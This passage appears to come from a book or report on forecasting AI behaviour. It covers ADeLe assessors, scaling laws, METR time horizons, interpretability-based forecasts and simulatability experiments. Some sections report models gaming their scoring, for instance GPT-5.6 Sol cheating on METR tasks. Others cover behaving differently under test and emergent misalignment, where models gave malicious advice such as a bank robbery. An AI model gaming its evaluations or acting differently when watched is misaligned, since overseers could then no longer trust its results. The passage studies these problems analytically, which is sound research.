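The ADeLe researchers ran 15 language models on the questions and trained a separate assessor for each model. Each assessor was a random forest, which averages the forecasts of many decision trees, each fitted to a different random sample of the data. Its inputs were the question's 18 demand levels and the chance that a random guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

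They compared these assessors with two others that did not use demand levels. One was a random forest that used embeddings, lists of numbers representing the words in a question. The other was LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small language model further trained to predict success from the question's text. The table gives averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

| Questions in the test | Measure | Demand levels | Embeddings | Fine-tuned model |
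|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | AUROC | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| | ECE | 0.011 | 0.032 | 0.043 |
| New tasks | AUROC | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| | ECE | 0.022 | 0.047 | 0.075 |
| New benchmarks | AUROC | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |
| | ECE | 0.037 | 0.114 | 0.121 |

On familiar tasks, the fine-tuned model ranked questions as well as the demand levels did, so the scales' advantages there were better calibration and faster training. Training one demand-based assessor took 4 seconds on an ordinary processor, while fine-tuning took 300 hours on a graphics processor. But the 4 seconds don't include the time GPT-4o takes to rate the questions, and every new question has to be rated too. If the base system is cheap to run, rating a question on 18 scales could easily cost more than answering it.

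The demand levels outperformed embeddings more clearly on new material. Embeddings did slightly worse than guessing on new benchmarks, and their AUROC for GPT-4o was only 0.398. The test itself may partly explain this, because holding back a hard benchmark raises the average success rate in the remaining records. An assessor that has learned little beyond that average will predict the highest chances of success on the hard questions.

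Results also differed between kinds of model. On new benchmarks, the demand-based assessor's AUROC was 0.826 for GPT-4o but 0.710 for o1, one of OpenAI's first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The fine-tuned assessor reached 0.704 for o1, so the scales barely improved the ranking, although the demand-based forecasts were much better calibrated. Most leading models are now reasoning models, and none of the 15 tested is newer than early 2025, so the o1 results are probably a better guide than the averages to how well ADeLe would work today.

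The ADeLe researchers attribute the drop in accuracy on new benchmarks mainly to gaps in their data. The 20 benchmarks leave out many combinations of demands, and few questions are hard enough that the strongest models fail them. The researchers expect broader and harder questions to bring accuracy back to the level on familiar tasks, which is plausible but still a hypothesis.

An AUROC of 0.84 is also less impressive than it sounds, because the benchmarks differ so much in difficulty. GPT-4o answered 27% of one set of chemistry questions correctly and 99% of a set on date arithmetic. If the 20 benchmarks were equally large, an assessor that only identified which benchmark a question came from and forecast GPT-4o's average on it would have an AUROC of about 0.81. It would also be perfectly calibrated, even though it would give every question in a benchmark the same forecast.

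ADeLe's assessor scored 0.88 when predicting GPT-4o's success on familiar tasks. This is better than benchmark averages alone would achieve, but much of its lead over guessing could come from telling hard benchmarks from easy ones. An assessor cannot have learned GPT-4o's average on a new benchmark, so the assessor's score of 0.826 there is better evidence that demand levels carry over to new material, although recognising that a whole benchmark is hard would still help.

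### Whether demand profiles explain failures

The *Nature* paper claims that the scales provide "causal explanation" as well as prediction, a claim that depends on ability profiles. To measure a model's ability on one scale, the researchers keep only the questions on which no other demand is higher. They plot the model's success rate at each level of demand and fit an S-shaped curve. The model's ability is the level at which it would succeed half the time. For Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, that level is 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences.

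A model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales should fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0 on the same scales. The explanation would be that its ability on the second scale, 2, is below the question's demand of 4.

The profiles can also explain confusing benchmark scores. One of the 15 models, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, got 61.8% on the easy part of the mathematics benchmark OlymMATH, 13.3% on the hard part, and 59.1% on GPQA, a set of science questions. According to the demand levels, GPQA needs less reasoning than the easy mathematics, but it also requires knowledge of natural and applied science that the mathematics doesn't. From the scores alone, GPQA would appear to need slightly more reasoning.

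Explaining a failure by comparing ability with demand is informative, but calling the explanation causal is premature. An ability score summarizes past successes and failures, so saying that a model failed because its ability was 2 and the demand was 4 partly means that it usually fails such questions. The explanation does add information, since the rubrics don't depend on any model's results and the profile identifies which demand was too high. But many demands rise together. Abstraction, for instance, correlates strongly with logical reasoning and critical thinking, so a high rating may accompany a failure without causing it. The preprint of *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* also reports that six of the dimensions predict about as well as all 19, so accurate forecasts don't show that every scale matters.

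The researchers argue that the DeepSeek model would do only slightly worse on easy school mathematics if its quantitative reasoning fell from 4.5 to 3, but much worse if it fell to 1. This is the right kind of claim for a causal explanation. To test it, someone would have to change one factor and hold the rest fixed, for example by rewriting questions so that only their quantitative demand rises.

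Even a successful test would leave the mechanism unexplained. Two models with identical profiles might work quite differently inside, and a profile doesn't explain why a model gave one wrong answer instead of another. Similarly, learning that a bridge collapsed because a lorry exceeded its weight limit helps whoever sends the next lorry, but an engineer who wants to strengthen the bridge needs a different explanation. A user can read the two profiles and compare them directly, but for the best forecasts the researchers recommend a trained assessor, a random forest, which is hard to read.

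### Scoring models and assessors as pairs

A forecast is useful only if the base system performs well enough, so *PredictaBoard* (2025) scores a language model and an assessor together, on familiar and unfamiliar questions. It provides well-known models' results on each question, along with some basic assessors, so that researchers can try to improve either member of the pair. According to Zhou and colleagues, the benchmark reports how many questions a pair must reject to keep errors within various limits. The remaining questions form the pair's "safe operating zone".

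Which of two models can answer more questions may depend on the error rate a user will accept. Suppose model A is right on 80% of questions, and its assessor can only sort them into two equal groups with success rates of 90% and 70%. Model B is right on about 70%, but its assessor can sort the questions into a group of 60%, where B's success rate is 97%, and a group of 40%, where it is 30%. If the user accepts errors in at most 5% of answers, A can't answer any questions, while B can answer 60% of them. If the user accepts 20%, A can answer every question and B only about 80%.

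This is a more practical comparison than AUROC or a table of average scores, because it reflects what a user gets. It still depends on the test questions resembling the user's own.

### Forecasts for whole models

Developers also want to predict how a model will perform before they train it. They often use scaling laws, which relate a model's error to its number of parameters and the amount of data and computation used to train it. Zhou and colleagues treat scaling laws as another case of predictable AI.

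The usual target is test loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text. In the simplest form, loss L depends on computation C through a power law,

L = aC^(−b),

where developers estimate a and b from smaller models. If b were 0.05, ten times as much computation would reduce the loss by about 11%, and another tenfold increase would reduce it by 11% again. On logarithmic axes this is a straight line, which developers can extend to larger models.

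Particular abilities are harder to forecast, and Zhou and colleagues list unexpected "emergent" capabilities among the reasons to study predictability. A smooth improvement can look sudden. Suppose a model must get ten digits right to answer a sum correctly, and its chance of getting each one right is independent of the others. As that chance rises from 80% to 90% and then 98%, the share of correct sums rises from 11% to 35% and then 82%. To forecast that share from the loss alone, a developer would have to work out how loss relates to accuracy on single digits, and then how digits combine into answers.

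Benchmark scores also depend on the mix of questions. Llama-3.1-405B was right on 62% of the questions the ADeLe researchers used to measure its scientific knowledge. Repeating the hardest ones 500 times would push its score below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3 on their scale. They propose forecasting abilities instead of scores. On their scales, the largest models in two families had only slightly higher abilities than the next largest.

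METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents on long tasks, uses a single feature to forecast success: how long the task would take a human expert. Zhou and colleagues report that an agent's chance of success follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of that time. It can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k),

where t is the human time, k sets how steeply success declines, and h is the agent's 50% time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time. With h = 4 hours and k = 1, the agent would complete 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. For a 99% chance of success, the task would have to take a person less than two and a half minutes. A headline figure of four hours therefore says little about which jobs a firm could leave unsupervised.

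Zhou and colleagues suggest that the curve arises because each step of a task carries a similar chance of failure. But a constant chance of failure per step would make success decline exponentially. For example, an agent that completed half of four-hour tasks would complete only 6% of sixteen-hour tasks. The observed decline is slower, so this can't be the full explanation. A mixture of easy and hard tasks of the same length might account for the difference. If so, human time alone leaves out a good deal about any single task.

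Two more problems with the method emerged in 2026. In May, METR reported in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In June, its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated. Longer tasks might solve the first problem. More data can't solve the second, because forecasters have to decide whether an agent that passes a test by exploiting its scoring has done the job, and most users would surely say it hasn't.

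### Rare harms, new work and behaviour under test

An assessor that predicts correctness can be trained on many successes and failures, but serious harms may be too rare to train one that predicts them. If a model caused no harm on any of 16,108 test questions, its true rate of harm could still be as high as about 1 in 5,400, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a service handling a million similar requests a day would cause about 186 harms daily. Zhou and colleagues also note that predicting rare events takes more than extrapolating an average.

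The standard scores can be misleading here too. If one request in 10,000 leads to harm, an assessor that always forecasts zero risk has an ECE of 0.0001, about a hundred times better than ADeLe's. Detecting the harmful requests is much harder. A filter that caught 90% of them and flagged 5% of the harmless ones would raise about 555 false alarms for each harmful request it caught.

Predicting success on new kinds of work is a separate difficulty. Even ADeLe's new benchmarks consist of written questions with answers that a program or another model can grade. Its scales don't yet cover images, robotics or navigation, and the researchers say that open-ended tasks and agents may need better automatic grading. An AUROC of 0.747 on an unfamiliar set of exam questions is therefore weak evidence that ADeLe can predict how well an agent would manage a company's accounts for a week. The agent might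 fail because of things that no exam question contains, such as a colleague's contradictory instructions.

ADeLe's scales also measure what a system can do, which may differ from what it tends to do (its propensities). *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses the same rubrics in a study of propensities. A co-author of ADeLe, who admits to probably being biased, argues in *recent progress on the science of evaluations* that extending the method to propensities could help researchers check whether systems are aligned and under control.

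That extension would still learn from tests, and a system may behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. This could happen without any intention to deceive, if training linked the style of test questions to more careful answers. In either case, the test records never include whatever distinguishes real use from testing, which is the same problem as with Program B's ice sensor. Making tests look more like real work would reduce the risk. Collecting records from real use would also reduce it, but those records only become available after the system is deployed.

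## Experiments that forecast behaviour from a model's internals

When two models pass all the same tests, as the separation theorem allows, an engineer can still look inside them for signs of how they will differ later. This helps only if a model's internals on familiar inputs indicate how it will treat unfamiliar ones. Researchers have tried such forecasts on tiny models built for the purpose, on single answers from a language model, and on a model whose behaviour changed far beyond the topic of its narrow training.

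### Two rules for matching brackets

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to label strings of brackets true or false. Two rules gave the correct label for every training string. Under the counting rule, a string is true if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones. Each training string satisfied both rules, like "(())", or neither, like "())", so a model could learn either one. The rules differ on strings such as "())(", which is true under the counting rule but false under the nesting rule.

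The models had one to three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and one of three levels of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. For each of the 18 combinations, Li and colleagues trained 15 models that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the training data. Every model reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings.

They then gave each model 1,000 strings that satisfy the counting rule but not the nesting rule, such as "())(". Sixty-six models followed the counting rule on all of them. Twenty-eight followed the nesting rule on at least 90% of the strings, but only three did so on every string. Another 18, all with one layer, based their answers on whether the first bracket was an opening one, which had no visible effect on familiar strings. Models with identical settings could differ by more than 90 percentage points in their results on these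 strings.

Li and colleagues looked at a model's attention heads to forecast which rule it would follow. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that determine how much weight each earlier symbol gets. In "())(", the number of opening brackets minus closing brackets is 1, 0, −1 and 0 after each successive symbol, so the third position breaks the nesting rule. Li and colleagues call a head hierarchical if its attention at the end of a string separates positions that break this rule from the others on at least 80% of the relevant familiar strings.

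Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head followed the nesting rule on most of the new strings. However, only 68% of the models that followed the rule had such a head. Li and colleagues also tested forecasts on models they had held back, and measured them by AUROC:

| Basis of the forecast | Held-out models, chosen at random | Held-out models with new settings |
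|---|---|---|
| Whether the model has a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five summary statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

On the random selection, the best forecasts used only how each model was set up and ignored its internals. Depth alone was enough to forecast many of these cases, since a third of the models had one layer and none of those learned the nesting rule.

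Predictions from the training settings were barely better than guessing on new settings, but the design of the test made this almost inevitable. The 30 models in each held-out group had the same depth and weight decay, and their settings differed only in the number of heads, which made no significant difference to the rule they learned. The 0.73 is more informative because it shows that a readable pattern can help distinguish models trained in nearly the same way.

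Anyone who thought of trying "())(" could learn more by running a few such strings through the model. Li and colleagues already knew both candidate rules when they looked for hierarchical heads. The summary statistics don't depend on that knowledge, but the forecaster that used them learned from other models whose answers to the new strings were already known.

Li and colleagues repeated the study with 79 larger transformers that turn English statements into questions. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model that moves the first auxiliary verb to the front produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?", while one that follows the sentence's structure moves "does" instead. Again, whether a model showed a certain kind of attention head on familiar sentences predicted which rule it would follow, with an AUROC of 0.76. The published precision and recall imply that about 53 of the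 79 models mostly followed the structural rule, so forecasting that rule for every model would be right 67% of the time. A forecast based on the head would be only slightly better, at about 72%.

### A pattern that can work against the rule it predicts

Li and colleagues also tested whether the attention patterns that predict the behaviour cause it. They made every head in the bracket models attend equally to all earlier symbols, which erases any pattern, and measured how the labels changed.

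The effect depended on the kind of head. Some heads always favour the positions that break the nesting rule. Models with these heads followed the rule less closely once the pattern was gone, as expected if the heads help to apply the rule. Other heads, which Li and colleagues call sign-matching, favour those positions only if the string's final count is negative. Models with sign-matching heads followed the rule more closely after the same change. A sign-matching head is therefore evidence that a model follows the rule, even though the head interferes with doing so.

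The reversal appears only when Li and colleagues classify heads by their attention on the new strings. When they classified heads by their attention on familiar strings, as forecasting requires, erasing the pattern tended to weaken the nesting rule for both kinds of head. On the new strings, a quarter of the sign-matching heads switched to favouring the positions that break the rule, which may partly explain the discrepancy. Li and colleagues call their result a proof that such cases exist, which seems about right.

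The question-forming models are a simpler example, in which some heads predicted behaviour without apparently affecting it. Erasing these heads' patterns changed the models' use of the structural rule by less than one percentage point on average.

An engineer who tested the bracket models only on familiar strings could also easily have dismissed the attention heads as unimportant. Erasing the attention patterns reduced accuracy on those strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on familiar and new strings correlated at just 0.24.

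### Using causes to forecast single answers

Knowing the causes of a model's behaviour proved more useful in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025). The study forecasts whether a language model, usually Llama-3-8B-Instruct, will answer individual questions correctly. It starts from explanations of how the model works that earlier researchers had proposed and tested.

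In a task called PriceTag, a model must determine whether a price falls within a range. A simple account is that it checks the price against the lower and upper limits separately, then outputs yes if both checks succeed. Huang and colleagues search for the parts of the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a question, that store these intermediate results.

The main method, **counterfactual simulation**, swaps a stored result from one question into another. Suppose the new question is whether $7 lies between $5 and $10. The forecaster copies the stored result of the lower-limit check, which should be a pass, into the model while the model answers a question it is known to get right, such as whether $3 lies between $5 and $10. The answer should change from no to yes. If swaps into several such questions have the expected effect, the forecaster predicts that the model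 will answer the new question correctly. If they don't, the model may not be following its usual procedure.

**Value probing**, a method that takes less compute, trains a linear classifier to read the stored result and uses the classifier's confidence as the forecast. The idea is that an ambiguous stored result often precedes a wrong answer.

Huang and colleagues compared these methods with two simpler ones. The first used the language model's confidence, which requires only its output probabilities. The second used a correctness probe, a classifier trained to distinguish right answers from wrong ones using activations at the last word of the prompt, regardless of their causal role. Each test set contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

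They also changed each task in two ways that should not matter to someone who understands the task, such as adding typing errors or using another currency. The table gives AUROC on familiar questions and after one of those changes, using the best version of the confidence score in each case.

| Task and change | Counterfactual simulation | Model's own confidence | Correctness probe |
|---|---|---|---|
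| Price ranges, with a different currency | 0.907 → 0.856 | 0.804 → 0.631 | 0.955 → 0.627 |
| Working out which of two people receives something, with names from another language | 0.999 → 0.997 | 0.935 → 0.767 | 0.822 → 0.607 |
| Recalling facts, with different worked examples in the prompt | 0.924 → 0.931 | 0.836 → 0.739 | 0.895 → 0.858 |
| Multiple-choice exams, with distracting text | 0.785 → 0.810 | 0.810 → 0.770 | 0.804 → 0.694 |
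| Following an instruction, with the prompt rephrased | 0.919 → 0.772 | 0.682 → 0.739 | 0.940 → 0.648 |

The correctness probe often did very well on familiar questions, but its accuracy dropped sharply after several of the changes. Counterfactual simulation was the best method on eight of the ten altered tasks, and its average AUROC was 13.84% above that of earlier methods. Value probing was less consistent.

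Counterfactual simulation gained most where researchers already had a clear account of how the model does the task. It gained little on the exam questions, which cover 57 subjects and for which researchers knew only how the model handles the multiple-choice format. Most real work is more like the exam questions than the price-range task.

The method also needs a lot of compute because it runs the model several times per question, but it needs no examples of wrong answers, which could help with rare failures. The study's baselines did not include an assessor that reads only the question, so the study doesn't show how much looking inside the model adds to such a forecast.

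Focusing on activations that affected the answer helped Huang and colleagues a great deal, whereas Li and colleagues could predict a rule from heads that did nothing to support it. Li and colleagues compared many models with each other, so any trace that usually accompanies a rule was useful. Huang and colleagues compared different inputs to one model, and an accidental sign of success on familiar inputs may disappear when the inputs change. But a causal role wasn't enough, since some activations in early layers strongly affected the answer but predicted its correctness poorly, probably because the model computed them properly whether or not it went wrong later.

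### Emergent misalignment

Researchers knew what kind of behaviour they wanted to forecast in both of those studies, but not in the case of **emergent misalignment**. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on 6,000 coding requests with insecure answers. The model then gave malicious replies to questions unrelated to code. They found this by questioning the model, and researchers looked for an internal explanation only later.

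In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 OpenAI study, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the effect by fine-tuning models on bad advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. For each area they generated 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They then gave each fine-tuned model 44 unrelated prompts and counted the replies that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. One model fine-tuned on wrong advice about cars, when asked for quick ways to make money, suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Fine-tuning on correct advice did not produce the effect.

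To find out what had changed inside the models, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few "features" from a very large set. Each feature is a direction in the space of possible activations. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) had already found readable features in a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, including one that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge.

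Wang and colleagues' search had three steps:

- They compared the average activity of 2.1 million features on the 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 whose activity rose most.
- They "steered" the model by adding each feature's direction to its activations, and selected ten that most strongly produced misaligned replies without making more than 10% of replies incoherent.
- They examined the text that activated those ten most strongly in order to interpret them.

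One of the ten, the "toxic persona" feature, was active in every misaligned model examined. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. These results are much better causal evidence than a correlation, but they don't show that the feature is the whole mechanism. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that misaligned models also have less activity in some other features, and that restoring several of these one at a time could realign the models.

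The most interesting claim for forecasting is that the toxic persona feature sometimes signalled misalignment before the 44-prompt test did. Wang and colleagues propose using such features as an early warning system. The behavioural test is a strong baseline, because asking 44 questions and grading the answers takes little effort. An internal signal is most useful if it appears earlier or reveals something the questions miss.

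They also report that features could distinguish aligned from misaligned models using a single prompt. But they had ranked the features by how much their activity rose in nine of the misaligned models, so the features separated the models in the study well partly because of how they were chosen. A stronger test would record forecasts for new fine-tuned models before anyone questions those models, and count false alarms as well as successes.

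### Persona vectors and forecasts from training data

Developers can use Chen and colleagues' work on **persona vectors** to try to identify a harmful dataset before training on it. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait, such as evil, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) or a tendency to make things up. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how developers can use these vectors to steer a model, monitor it, or screen its training data.

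Screening relies on the projection difference, which compares a training answer with the answer the model would have given by itself:

projection difference = (a_training − a_own) · v

Here v is the persona vector, scaled to length 1, and the two a's are the model's average activations for the two answers. In an artificial example with only two activations, if v = (0.6, 0.8), the training answer gives (2, 3) and the model's own answer gives (1, 1), then the projection difference is (2 − 1) × 0.6 + (3 − 1) × 0.8 = 2.2. A large positive value suggests that training on this answer would push the model towards the trait. Subtracting the activations for the model's own answer corrects for questions that would produce high values whatever the answer.

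According to the textbook, this can catch examples missed by ordinary filters, which use a language model to read the text. This is plausible because harmful data can look harmless. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on chemistry answers from a public question-and-answer site. Even the most upvoted answers produced some broad misalignment, although the most downvoted produced more.

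But a vector named after a trait may not predict that trait in a new setting. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) applied seven of these trait directions to advice. The sycophancy direction only weakly separated replies in which pushback against the user was central from replies with none (AUROC 0.57).

Zhang and colleagues tried to forecast which questions a model would answer most harmfully after fine-tuning. They recorded the model's activations on each question before fine-tuning, measured them along 150 random directions, and fitted a linear model to the harmfulness scores after fine-tuning. On held-out questions, the linear model explained 20–50% of the variation in scores. The pre-trained model's own harmfulness scores, a purely behavioural baseline, had an average correlation of 0.30 with its scores after fine-tuning on the two larger sets of questions,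 which corresponds to about 9% of the variation.

The apparent gain from internal evidence is large, but the linear model had the advantage of learning from the fine-tuned model's scores on other questions, so it could not have produced a forecast before the fine-tuning. A question's activations also reflect its topic, so a forecaster given only the text might do nearly as well. Developers can also easily track training loss, which fell as misalignment rose in most of Zhang and colleagues' runs.

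Researchers still disagree about whether emergent misalignment has a stable internal signature. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), three of the five highest-ranked attention heads are in the same locations in every fine-tuned model. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), however, reports that misalignment produced by narrow fine-tuning depended heavily on seemingly minor properties of the training data. The models' internal representations drifted back and forth during training, whether the models were becoming more or less aligned. A warning system that works for one dataset may therefore fail after small changes to the text.

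### Whether interpretation can count as evaluation

Researchers can also use forecasts to test interpretations, which often sound convincing without being right. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that studying a model's workings could be a better way to evaluate it than measuring its performance alone. For this, they say, interpretations must be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive.

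They illustrate this with a translation model that must choose a grammatical gender for "the doctor" in Spanish. Suppose one neuron is active whenever the model chooses the masculine form. If every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, the neuron might respond to the profession or to the gender, and we can't tell which from the training data. The two interpretations make different predictions about a sentence describing a woman doctor, so testing the model on one could prove one of the interpretations wrong.

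Lee and colleagues grade four families of current methods and concede that none meets all three conditions. They judge that attention patterns meet none of the three, which seems too harsh given Li and colleagues' results, although those results come from very small models and simple tasks.

Other researchers give more specific reasons for doubt. Lee and colleagues describe a feature linked to refusals that researchers had found using chat conversations, but that did not carry over when the same model read ordinary web text. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 progress update in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks and gave the method lower priority. Templeton and colleagues said in 2024 that their set of features was incomplete and that they lacked rigorous ways to check whether it captured what the model computes. They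 also warned against reading too much into a feature for deception, since a model can represent lying without lying.

Lee and colleagues' argument is about what interpretation could do if it met their conditions, so these doubts don't defeat it. But the doubts do count against using interpretation today as the main evidence that a system is safe. None of these forecasts has a guarantee like that of a compact proof, and the best results depend on knowing in advance which rule or mechanism to look for.

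A warning from a model's internals is still useful if it prompts more testing, but the absence of a warning is much weaker evidence. For example, if following the nesting rule were dangerous, an inspector who approved every bracket model without a hierarchical head would approve about a third of the dangerous ones.

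## Experiments on whether explanations help observers predict

People who use an AI system rarely see its internals. They are more likely to see an explanation, such as a list of the inputs that most affected the output or a paragraph by the model about its own answer. Researchers test whether such explanations improve simulatability, which is how well an observer can predict a model's outputs.

### How a simulatability test works

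In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) ran two kinds of test adapted from a 2017 proposal by Doshi-Velez and Kim. In **forward simulation**, an observer studies examples of a model's inputs and outputs, then predicts its output for new inputs. In **counterfactual simulation**, the observer sees one input and its output, then predicts what the model would do if part of that input changed. An explanation is useful to the extent that it makes these predictions more accurate.

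Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan to a 30-year-old who earns £25,000. The observer must predict its decision for a 30-year-old who earns £35,000. She should expect the model to accept the second applicant if the explanation for the first refusal was an income below £30,000, but to refuse again if the explanation was the applicant's age.

Flaws in the design can make an explanation look more useful than it is. Some explanations include the model's predicted probability, so an observer who sees one for the input she has to predict can find the answer in it. She can also score well by ignoring the model and answering the question herself. If a model labels 85% of film reviews correctly, someone who always names the true sentiment will predict its output 85% of the time. Hase and Bansal therefore kept the explained examples separate from the test cases. They also balanced the cases between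 right and wrong outputs, which cuts the score from always giving the true answer to 50%.

An observer who can predict a model's outputs may still be unable to tell which ones are wrong. For example, an observer can predict the complaint router that always picks the same department without knowing which complaints belong elsewhere.

### Visible models and unusual apartments

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports the same gap in experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model used either two features, floor area and the number of bathrooms, or eight. Some participants could read its equation, while others saw only its predictions. Every version gave the same prediction for each apartment, so any difference in what people did came from how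 the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, participants practised on ten apartments. For twelve more, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the real price. People who could see the two-feature equation guessed the model's predictions most accurately. But they didn't follow those predictions noticeably more closely than people with the opaque eight-feature version, even though the model was more accurate than the participants.

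The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high. Participants who could see the equation were less likely to correct these errors. Someone can simulate a model perfectly and still miss its mistakes. Suppose a model adds $1,000 per square foot and $300,000 per bathroom, then subtracts $200,000. It would price a 700-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms at $1.4 million. An observer can calculate that figure exactly without considering whether anyone would pay an extra $600,000 for two more bathrooms.

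Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people overlooked the odd layout because the equation gave them too much to look at. In a later experiment, they showed some participants a note pointing out the unusual apartments, and the difference between visible and hidden models almost disappeared. In another, participants estimated each price before seeing the model. Those who then saw an equation corrected the model's mistakes better than similar participants had in the earlier experiments. Both results support the suspicion, but the participants were members of the public doing an unfamiliar task, and a professional valuer might notice the odd layout even with the equation on the screen.

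### Five methods of explanation

The apartment models were simple equations. Hase and Bansal instead tested explanations of neural networks that either classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, or predicted from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000. Their observers were 32 students with some training in computer science or statistics, who gave over 2,100 responses.

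They compared five methods:

- LIME fits a simple linear equation to the model's behaviour near one input and lists the weights.
- Anchor gives a rule under which the model will very probably produce the same output.
- The prototype method shows the most similar case that the model has learned.
- The decision-boundary method shows a series of edits that would change the output.
- The composite combines the other four.

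Students predicted the model's outputs, studied the examples again with explanations, and then predicted the same outputs again. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. The first two result columns split the responses by task, and the last two split the same responses by type of test.

| Method | Film reviews | Income | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
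| Accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the two changes in bold were statistically significant at the 5% level. Even these are weak evidence, because on average one comparison in twenty would pass that test by chance if none of the methods worked. Seeing the examples twice could also account for some of any improvement. The other methods may still help, because the study's margins of error were 8 to 13 points either way and it could easily have missed a real gain of five points.

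Students' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones helped in the counterfactual test. They rated the composite method among the best, but it did not clearly improve their predictions.

Explanations might still help people do their jobs, which is a different outcome from helping them predict the AI. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) asked eight sleep clinicians to mark brief disturbances in overnight recordings. When the clinicians used AI to review their finished work, a transparent version improved their detection of single events by a median of about 30% over an opaque one. The transparent version also showed confidence scores and the decision threshold, so the explanations may not account for all of the improvement. The study didn't test whether the clinicians could predict what the AI would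 mark.

### Feeling able to predict a system

The students in Hase and Bansal's study rated how well an explanation showed the model's reasons, which is only loosely related to prediction. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) developed a direct measure of how well people feel able to predict a system. They used expert ratings, interviews and a trial to reduce 60 candidate statements to six. Users rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7, and the score is the average.

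| Aspect | What the two statements cover |
|---|---|
| Effective | The system behaves predictably, and the user can tell which responses are likely |
| Epistemic | The user has seen enough responses to predict the system, and knows from them what it will probably do |
| Aleatory | The user can tell the reasons for the system's decisions, and its behaviour has a consistent pattern |

The last two names come from the distinction between reducible uncertainty and randomness, though the statement about reasons fits it poorly. Someone may know why a roulette wheel stopped where it did but not know where it will stop next. An explanation could also raise the score through that statement alone. If agreement with it rose from 3 to 6, the average would rise by half a point even if the user could predict no better than before.

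In the first of two studies, 200 people each saw one of five versions of an imaginary classifier that labelled coloured shapes A or B. The versions differed in how many examples people saw and how consistent the labels were. The version people saw accounted for about a quarter of the variation in their scores, so the scale responds to differences in predictability. Scores for the three aspects were so closely correlated (0.88 to 0.90) that for most purposes the scale measures a single feeling.

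For the second study, Schuff and colleagues used a working classifier of restaurant reviews. It looks up a score for each word in a dictionary, adds the scores, and labels the review positive if the total is above zero. It handles negation and contractions poorly. For example, it labels "Wasn't good" positive but "I do not like it!" negative. The explanations showed how much each word's score contributed to the total, so they were faithful to the classifier by design.

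Another 200 people, in eight groups of 25, each saw 20 labelled reviews, half of them with the wrong label. They then predicted the labels of new reviews and filled in the scale. Six groups had the ordinary classifier with either no explanation, a heatmap that coloured the important words, or a bar chart of the same values. Three of these groups could also type in their own sentences and see the result. The other two groups had no explanations and a classifier that added random noise to each word's score.

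The noise made many reviews hard for anyone to predict. For a five-word review with a total score of 0.5, the lower noise setting would push the total below zero roughly 29% of the time, and the higher setting nearly 40% of the time. Even an observer who understood the classifier perfectly would mispredict the label that often.

Heatmaps made the classifier feel more predictable than bar charts did, but the form of explanation had no detectable effect on how many labels people predicted correctly. Noise made people's predictions significantly worse at both settings, but it did not detectably reduce how predictable the classifier felt to them.

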